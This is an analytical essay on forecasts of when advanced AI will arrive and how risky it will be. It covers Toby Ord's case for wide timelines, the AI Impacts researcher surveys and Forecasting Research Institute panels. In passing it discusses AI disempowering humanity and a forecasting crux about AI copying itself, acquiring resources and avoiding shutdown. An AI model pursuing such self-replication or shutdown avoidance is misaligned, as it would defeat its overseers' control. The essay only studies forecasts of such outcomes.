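Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more specific about what was missing. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AI agents could not yet replace an employee. Karpathy said they weren't intelligent enough, could not use computers properly, handled images and other media poorly, and did not remember what people taught them. He thought researchers could solve these problems in about a decade. When Patel asked why it would not take one year or fifty, Karpathy said his estimate was an intuition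 from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

Karpathy changed his mind about part of this within two months. He concluded that agents had crossed a "threshold of coherence" in December. In one of his examples, described in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, an agent took 30 minutes to build a video-analysis dashboard that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. He joined Anthropic in May 2026. His team there will use Claude to speed up the research behind the company's largest training runs, according to *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy* (Buntz, 2026).

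By October 2026 he was saying that advanced AI could do in weeks some work that had taken leading experts years. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports that he added that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit. So his doubts about coding agents were soon out of date. Progress in coding is weaker evidence about continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, because an agent can finish a long programming task without remembering anything from the last one.

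The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that computation brings diminishing returns. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much computation as the last, steady progress needs exponential growth in computation, and companies can't pay for that indefinitely. The acceleration at Anthropic is only a weak test of this argument, because it suggests that progress can speed up without faster growth in training computation but doesn't show what will happen when spending grows more slowly.

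### Ord's wide forecast

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that people should hold wide timelines rather than short or long ones, so he does not conclude from such arguments that AI is far off. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Ord's main reason for a wide forecast is the lasting disagreement among intelligent, well-informed people. When two equally good judges disagree, each is closer to the truth about half the time. Someone with a narrow forecast must therefore believe that she is much better placed than the people who disagree with her. Ord thinks this belief is rarely reasonable, because those people come from different fields and nobody can fully assess all their evidence.

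Ord also points out that many of the experts have wide forecasts themselves. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, and Ord examines his forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The forecast gave a 28% chance that such AI would arrive during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later.

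Ord worries that a policymaker who hears only "four years" will think of something like three to five. Kokotajlo meant that AI could arrive anywhere from next year to 25 years from now, with a one-in-five chance of falling outside that range. Ord's own median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. He thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that AI will arrive in the next five years.

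A range this wide makes the conditional risk of catastrophe harder to estimate. If AI arrives in 2028, it will probably come from today's companies under much the same governments. By 2035, Ord thinks, a crash may have removed some of those companies, China may lead in chips, and mass unemployment may have changed what voters want from regulation.

### When to pool forecasts

Ord suggests that people could do a lot worse than simply mixing the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023 for AI able to replace 99% of remote jobs. A mixture averages the probabilities that the experts give to each year. If each expert has equal weight, its spread follows from

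variance of the mixture = average variance of the forecasts + variance of their means

The mixture is therefore wider than the experts' individual forecasts are on average, and the more the experts disagree, the wider it gets. The extra width is appropriate if they have seen much the same evidence but interpret it differently, because one of them may have the better interpretation and nobody can tell who.

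Mixing experts' forecasts equally is wrong if each expert has separate evidence. Suppose one expects a wait of 8 years and another 16, each with a standard deviation of 4 years. An equal mixture has a mean of 12 years and a standard deviation of 5.7, which is wider than either expert's forecast. But if the two forecasts were independent measurements of the same quantity, with normally distributed errors and no other information, combining them would give the same mean and a standard deviation of 2.8, which is narrower than either.

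AI forecasters are mostly in the first situation, since they discuss the same benchmarks, company revenues and growth in computation. Erdil and Matthew Barnett, his colleague at Epoch AI, were still at or near opposite ends of the range. This supports Ord's preference for a mixture. It also means that twenty forecasters who all rely on METR's chart should count for much less than twenty independent opinions.

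Deferring to other experts creates a similar problem. One reader of Ord's essay gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five, and said that allowing for other experts' views made his forecast only a bit wider. He usually gives probabilities closer to the view he held before deferring to anyone. If everyone adjusted their forecasts towards the average before publishing them, anyone who pooled them would count the same opinions several times.

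The formula for combining forecasts can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 0.4%, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did, and another gives 50%. Averaging the probabilities gives 25%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds, another common method, gives 6%. With the geometric mean, a single forecast of 0% would make the result zero. Averaging the probabilities suits someone who suspects that the low figure comes from a flawed model. Using the geometric mean means treating extreme confidence as a sign of knowledge, which is hard to justify when a forecast rests on a chain of ten uncertain guesses.

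Neither method can remove the spread that comes from different definitions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition requires robots, Erdil's requires only remote work, and Ord's requires neither.

Evidence should narrow a pooled forecast when some of the experts expected that evidence more than others did. Each expert's weight should then rise or fall in proportion to the probability she gave to what happened. Kokotajlo's August settings implied less than a 4% chance of the speed-up at Anthropic, but whether his forecast should gain or lose weight depends on the probabilities other people gave.

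Suppose a forecaster who expects AGI soon had given the speed-up a 4% chance, and one who expects it later had given it 1%. If the two forecasters started with equal weights, the speed-up would shift those weights to 80% and 20%. If the first gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving after 2045, the second gives it 50%, and neither changes her forecast, the pooled chance of such a late arrival falls from 27.5% to 14%. The more likely METR's estimate is to be wrong, the less the weights should shift.

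These numbers still leave a one-in-seven chance of AGI after 2045. Ord wrote before METR's investigation, when he thought there was too little evidence to settle the date. METR's report is a good reason to move some of his probability to earlier years, but it has much less bearing on whether AI still lacks something essential, and most of the case for a very long wait depends on that possibility.

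## The AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning researchers

Ord's suggested mixture combines the forecasts of three people who had studied timelines closely. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed thousands of machine-learning researchers, most of whom work mainly on other questions. In 2023, only 7.6% of them said they had thought "a great deal" about when AI would surpass people at everything. Their answers give the broadest picture of what the field expects, but the dates they give shift by decades depending on how the question is worded.

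### How the surveys work

AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time. In 2016 it wrote to authors from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 replied, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019). In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the authors from the same two conferences and got 738 replies, a response rate of 17%. In 2023 it wrote to authors from six venues, offered each $50, and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results for 2022 and 2023.

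The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

Half of the respondents say how many years it will take for the probability of success to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the probability of success within 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers fit a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's three answers. For every year, they then take the mean of the probabilities from all the fitted curves. The headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

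A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through all three points of a respondent's forecast. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years and whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. But curves that match all three points barely change the combined forecast, and the method of combining individual forecasts matters more. If three people give probabilities of 5%, 10% and 90% for the same year, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. Adamczewski uses the median, but has very little confidence that it is an improvement over the mean.

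### The dates since 2016

The researchers also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which they call the full automation of labour. The combined forecasts were:

| Survey | 10% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

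In the December 2024 survey, the 50% date for all tasks moved earlier again, to 2042. The results did not come out until September 2026, so the newest date in the series was already almost two years old and did not reflect the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic.

The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is too large to be chance. The four added venues don't explain it, because researchers who published there gave almost the same date as the others. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Respondents changed their forecasts much less for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Respondents expected most of these tasks within ten years, which left less room for the dates to move. But the expected wait until AI could do all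 tasks fell by more than a third, which suggests that respondents had mostly revised their view of what would remain after the listed tasks.

### How the wording changes the date

Researchers forecast later arrival when asked for probabilities than when asked for dates. In 2023, the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years among people who supplied dates, and within 34 years among people who supplied probabilities. AI Impacts assigned people to the two groups at random, so the groups should have held much the same beliefs. Asking for probabilities also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

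Grace and colleagues do not explain this effect. Asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% may encourage people to assume there is such a year, while asking for a probability at a fixed date may make it easy to give a low number. The gap is large when converted into difficulty. If training computation kept growing fourfold a year, it would grow by about 10 orders of magnitude in 17 years and about 20 in 34.

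The choice between tasks and occupations matters even more. Adamczewski gives the median answers from 2023, before any curve fitting:

| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

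In all three surveys from 2016 to 2023, the 50% dates in the combined forecasts for the questions about tasks and occupations were more than sixty years apart, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the two questions as logically equivalent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close.

Both questions included an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption, so if respondents followed it, the wait for economic deployment that Sarma and colleagues mention can't explain the gap. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisrupted. And before the question about occupations, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons,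 retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated.

That sequence may have brought hard cases to mind. In their own 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the median forecast for a 50% chance of AI that could do 90% of human tasks was 25 years away, compared with 50 years for 99% of tasks. People who think about the last few per cent of tasks may therefore give much later dates than people who think about AI in general.

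Most respondents probably have no settled estimate of how hard advanced AI is to build. If they did, two randomly assigned groups would not have given dates decades apart for nearly the same goal. The 2023 dates are also inconsistent because respondents expected surgeons and AI researchers to be automated later than all tasks, which should include everything those two jobs involve.

Some of the answers were consistent, though. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that had covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need another 15 at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years in the combined forecast for all tasks. These projections are based on a constant pace, but 60% of respondents said progress had been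 faster in the second half of their time in the area.

Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted waits until AI can do all tasks and until it can do all occupations both shrank by a little over a third. Respondents may therefore be better at noticing that AI has come closer than at judging how far away it is. But from 2016 to 2022 the two forecasts moved in opposite directions. The date for tasks moved one year earlier and the date for occupations moved 26 years later, though relatively few people answered the question about occupations.

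The forecast of 2116 for all occupations also averages two very different sets of answers. Adamczewski found that, for the years 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. Few respondents in either group believe the date that averaging produces.

He recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations, partly because journalists and others have reported the earlier date far more often. The combined answers give a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining them is a reasonable compromise if nobody can say which wording is better. However, the middle half of respondents still gave probabilities ranging from 1% to 60% that full automation would be feasible by 2048.

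### The chance of catastrophe

Respondents in 2023 also judged how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humanity in the long run, assuming it will exist at some point. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Most respondents (64%) gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

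Each respondent then received one of three further questions. All three began "What probability do you put on" and asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the period:

| Cause named in the question | Period | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | No limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
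| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | No limit | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues show the means for these three questions only in a chart.

The second question produced a median twice as high as the first, though it should have produced a lower one, because losing control of AI is just one way in which AI could destroy humanity. The shares of respondents who answered at least 10% differ by only four percentage points, which could be due to chance. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small difference around the halfway point was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

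The question about outcomes assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and it covers any extremely bad result. Both features should raise the probability, yet fewer respondents gave an answer of at least 10% than on the other three questions. Their answers may have been lower because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Wording therefore affects the estimates of risk too, though less than it affects the dates.

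Uncertainty about dates still matters for a forecast of catastrophe by a given year. Suppose the conditional risk is 9%, the mean for extremely bad outcomes, and stays the same whenever AI arrives. The combined forecast for all tasks gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2047 and 80% by 2110. Multiplying these by 9% gives a risk of 4.5% from AI that arrives by 2047 and 7.2% from AI that arrives by 2110. In Adamczewski's reconstruction, the forecast for all occupations gives only a 20% chance by 2051 and 50% by 2110, so the corresponding risks are 1.8% and 4.5%.

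### Whether earlier arrival goes with higher risk

The assumption that the conditional risk is the same whenever AI arrives may be wrong, and the surveys provide little evidence either way. The outcome question does not specify an arrival date, and Grace and colleagues do not report whether respondents who expected AI sooner also expected more risk.

Comparisons between groups and between years give mixed hints about whether expecting advanced AI sooner goes with expecting a higher risk of catastrophe. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others, and their median on the extinction questions was 10%, against 5% for the North American and European groups. But on the question about outcomes, the median probability of extremely bad ones was 5% in all three groups. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected arrival date moved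 13 years earlier, but the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%.

Respondents also disagreed about whether slower progress would help. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 39% chose faster and 27% chose the current speed.

The surveys' closest measure of alignment difficulty is a question about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 57% of respondents considered this problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI, and 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. They rated it harder than respondents had in 2016, but did not generally think it more valuable to work on at the time than other problems.

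These answers rank alignment against other research problems but don't estimate how many years of work it needs, so a forecaster can't use them to judge whether the work will be finished before advanced AI arrives. Respondents did give a view on the timing of one part of alignment. About 61% thought it unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical leading AI system's choices.

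### Objections to the surveys

The response rate was 15%, so the people who answered might differ from those who did not. Researchers worried about AI could have been keener to take part. Grace and colleagues say the rate is normal for such a large survey. They also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women, highly cited researchers, and people in industry or in Asia were all less likely to answer. Differences in citations and between industry and academia had little effect on the estimates of risk. However, people in Asia tended to expect AI sooner and rate the risk higher, so their lower response rate would bias the results towards later dates and lower risk.

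Such comparisons cannot show whether non-respondents with the same background held different opinions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* offers a better test of the risk estimates, using respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about AI, and their median answer to the extinction questions was still 5%.

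Few people quit the survey after seeing the questions. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. AI Impacts calculates that the median answer to the extinction question would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped that question had been among the least worried.

Who is invited to a survey can affect its results more than who replies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that attendees of a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than attendees of two general AI conferences. AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting researchers who published at general venues, but as a result most of its respondents are not specialists in human-level AI.

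Anchoring is a more serious worry for the risk estimates. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk that were nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events such as death by lightning. Machine-learning researchers who write 5% may also mean a much smaller probability.

AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it is unlikely that they all meant tiny numbers. Respondents who had thought more about the subject gave a higher median, 9%, though they may have thought about it because they were worried. These are good reasons to believe that respondents see a real danger, but weaker reasons to trust the 5% figure. AI Impacts has not repeated the lightning experiment on its own respondents,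 and superforecasters have given much lower estimates.

AI Impacts also acknowledges that it does not know what disasters respondents had in mind. The question covers severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and some respondents mentioned other dangers in written comments. The answers therefore do not fully support reports that researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction.

Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that experts often predict their own fields badly. Sarma and colleagues add that AGI forecasting has no record of resolved predictions for checking the respondents' accuracy. Averaging many guesses cancels some individual errors, but surveying more researchers would not remove an error caused by the wording of a question, which moves most answers in the same direction.

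AI Impacts argues that the guesses are still useful, because they disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about it, and because governments that make policy without forecasts are relying on unstated guesses of their own. The first point holds even if the risk estimates are inaccurate. But respondents' answers to slightly different questions don't justify enough confidence in 2047 or 2042 to plan around either date.

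## Forecasting panels on arrival and risk

AI Impacts' respondents each filled in a questionnaire alone, and few had thought much about the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has sought more considered answers by having experts and superforecasters argue for weeks or months and write down their reasons. It also asks the same people about both arrival and risk, which helps show whether those who think catastrophe unlikely expect advanced AI to arrive late or to arrive safely.

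### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risk or existential risk in general. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) explains that participants revised their forecasts in teams over four stages and could win prizes for good written reasons. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, participants also predicted what the other forecasters would say. The institute rewarded those who came closest, a method called reciprocal scoring.

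One question asked when a single AI system would meet four tests. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the examiners try to catch it out, answer questions in many expert fields, solve programming problems from job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. On risk, "catastrophe" meant that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar gives the median risk estimates in a companion post:

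| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI (50% chance) | 2060 | 2046 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that months of debate changed few minds in either group, even among the most active participants and even though people could earn money for persuading others. Some participants blamed the format. One doubted that written comment threads could handle such a complex subject, and another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question by the time it came.

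The experts were also an unusual group, so their 3% is weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, who commonly worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were especially open to strange ideas.

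People who did well at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of risk. In the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. But that top fifth included only five AI experts, and the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another's answers, which may only mean that they know each other well.

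### Late arrival or safe arrival

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070 and to estimate the chance of human extinction. AGI here meant AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, or AI that changes the world as profoundly. The medians among those who answered were:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
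| Extinction from AI by 2100 (tournament answer) | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

When everyone supposes that AGI arrives by 2070, the gap narrows only from about ninefold to sixfold. It should almost close if the superforecasters' estimates were low because they expect AGI to arrive late.

Multiplying the probability of arrival by the conditional risk also shows that the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk depend mostly on what they expect to happen once AGI exists. AGI that arrives by 2070 adds 0.13 percentage points to their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100. If they adopted the experts' 20% chance of arrival, it would add 0.2 points. If they kept their own probability of arrival but adopted the experts' conditional risk, it would add 0.78 points.

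This arithmetic combines medians from separate questions, and only 23 AI experts answered the conditional questions. Those questions also covered extinction from any cause, not just AI. Still, the two adjustments differ so much in size that modest errors would not reverse the result.

The bottom row shows that allowing another century triples the superforecasters' estimate of the risk but hardly changes the experts'. Many superforecasters seem to think that AGI could destroy humanity, but that it would take a long time.

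### The sceptics and the concerned

The institute followed this up with an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

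Neither group persuaded the other. The sceptics' median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

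"Existential catastrophe" here meant only human extinction or a collapse, lasting at least a million years, to fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI permanently controls a large and prosperous human population would not count.

Participants searched for cruxes, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most questions about AI capabilities and near-term economic effects were weaker cruxes.

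The selection of participants partly explains this small effect. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, and it points out that they would already disagree less if one short-run question could be expected to settle much of their dispute. Learning the answer to a question can also change each person's forecast a good deal without bringing the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant whose forecast starts at 25% and who gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, her forecast drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her forecast rises to 29.7%.

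The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and about demonstrations of AI seeking power, since theoretical arguments had not convinced them. Evidence that alignment is easy would therefore reassure many of the concerned group without changing most sceptics' views.

The answers about the longer run were closer together, with one exception:

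| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force that determines the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all cognitive work this century, so its late arrival cannot explain the gap in risk by 2100. If every catastrophe requires such AI by then, the risk given its arrival is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned.

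The exception is the date when AI displaces humans, on which the groups' medians are 405 years apart. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. They agreed with the concerned group about how hard it is to build AI that surpasses humans at intellectual work, but thought it would be far harder to get from there to AI powerful enough to displace humanity. So late arrival does matter to their forecast, because they expect AI to dominate humans only long after AGI arrives.

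The thousand-year question is harder to interpret because the institute changed the outcome as well as the period. Severe harm included a halving of the human population or average well-being below 4 out of 10. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times their estimate for existential catastrophe. They must therefore expect most of the harm to fall short of existential catastrophe, or to come later than an even spread implies. The medians do not show how much each contributes.

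Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to broader worldviews. Sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with many steps. In the discussion of the results, one reader defended them, arguing that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a longer argument. Another replied that such arguments are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record is a strong warning sign. The strength of that warning sign depends on whether a good record on short-term geopolitical questions carries over to AI.

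Several sceptics thought their own estimates were alarming. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies.

### A panel with a demanding definition

Since mid-2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. By the formula for mixtures in the discussion of Ord, a pooled forecast from this panel should be about 40% wider than a typical member's.

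The panel made its AGI forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

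The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

News reports tend to leave out the condition that AGI arrives this century. The experts' probability of AGI by 2050 is only about 40% after allowing for the 20% chance that it does not arrive this century. Their probability reaches 50% in about 2057, assuming it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

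Almost every part of the definition makes the date later. AI must succeed in every occupation, so the date depends on the last one in which it does. The system also has to be on sale within a price limit, and most of the panel has to agree that it qualifies. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will take five years to agree should answer 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute had once confused an event with the panel's opinion of it in another question. According to comments on its post *Introducing LEAP*, it revised the post and its report after the blogger titotal and others pointed out the error.

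The same survey suggests that forecasts depend heavily on which capability is being forecast. Experts gave even odds that AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, twenty years before their median for AGI. The 2022 superforecasters' answers varied just as much with the definition. They gave even odds on "advanced AI" by 2060, but by 2070 only a 13% chance of AGI and a 3.8% chance of transformative AI, defined as growth of more than 15% in world output in one year.

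Some of this variation is inconsistency. In the same follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 3% chance that growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2100, lower than their answer for 2070. Like many of AI Impacts' respondents, they probably have no firm estimate of how difficult advanced AI is to build.

### Faster progress and higher risk

In its next wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP asked how the speed of progress affects risk. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave these chances that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

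| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A forecaster who accepts these figures and moves ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress adds 0.8 points to her estimate of the risk by 2100. So timing matters a good deal to an individual's estimate, though it explains little of the disagreement between the groups in the tournament. The 2022 superforecasters also more than quadrupled their own risk estimate when told to assume AGI by 2070.

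Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act first. Experts consider smaller disasters likely, with a median forecast of a 62% chance that AI causes an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

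Advanced AI that exists by 2030 has seventy years to cause a catastrophe before the forecast ends, but in the slow scenario it may have far fewer, so the fivefold difference does not reflect only the value of extra time.

Even when assuming rapid progress, LEAP's experts gave a lower risk than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave without that assumption. This is another reason to think that the tournament's AI experts were unusually worried, although the two panels included different kinds of expert.

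### How well the forecasters have done

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
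| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected AI to be harder than it was, and the superforecasters were further off. Weighting the groups by these probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 over all four results. But that treats the results as independent, when all four probably reflect the same unexpected progress in language models. If they count as one surprise of average size, they favour the experts by less than 3 to 1.

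Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, partly because experts did worse on climate technology. For example, superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' better results on AI may therefore come partly from a general tendency to expect fast technical change, although different experts answered the two sets of questions. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

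LEAP's experts also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a top score of 14% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter cautioned that 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had collectively solved three already.

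The panel's forecasts of time horizons went out of date even faster. In April and May 2026, experts expected the best 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. Before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. From there, even at the experts' pace, the best horizon would pass eight hours in early 2027, about three years before their median forecast.

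In October 2026, Todd, who is on the panel, compared how accurate the groups had been. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers had done better but had still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that anything they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

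The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may take years to confirm the proof. He had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

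Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd had guessed $225 billion for the leading companies, which may prove too high.

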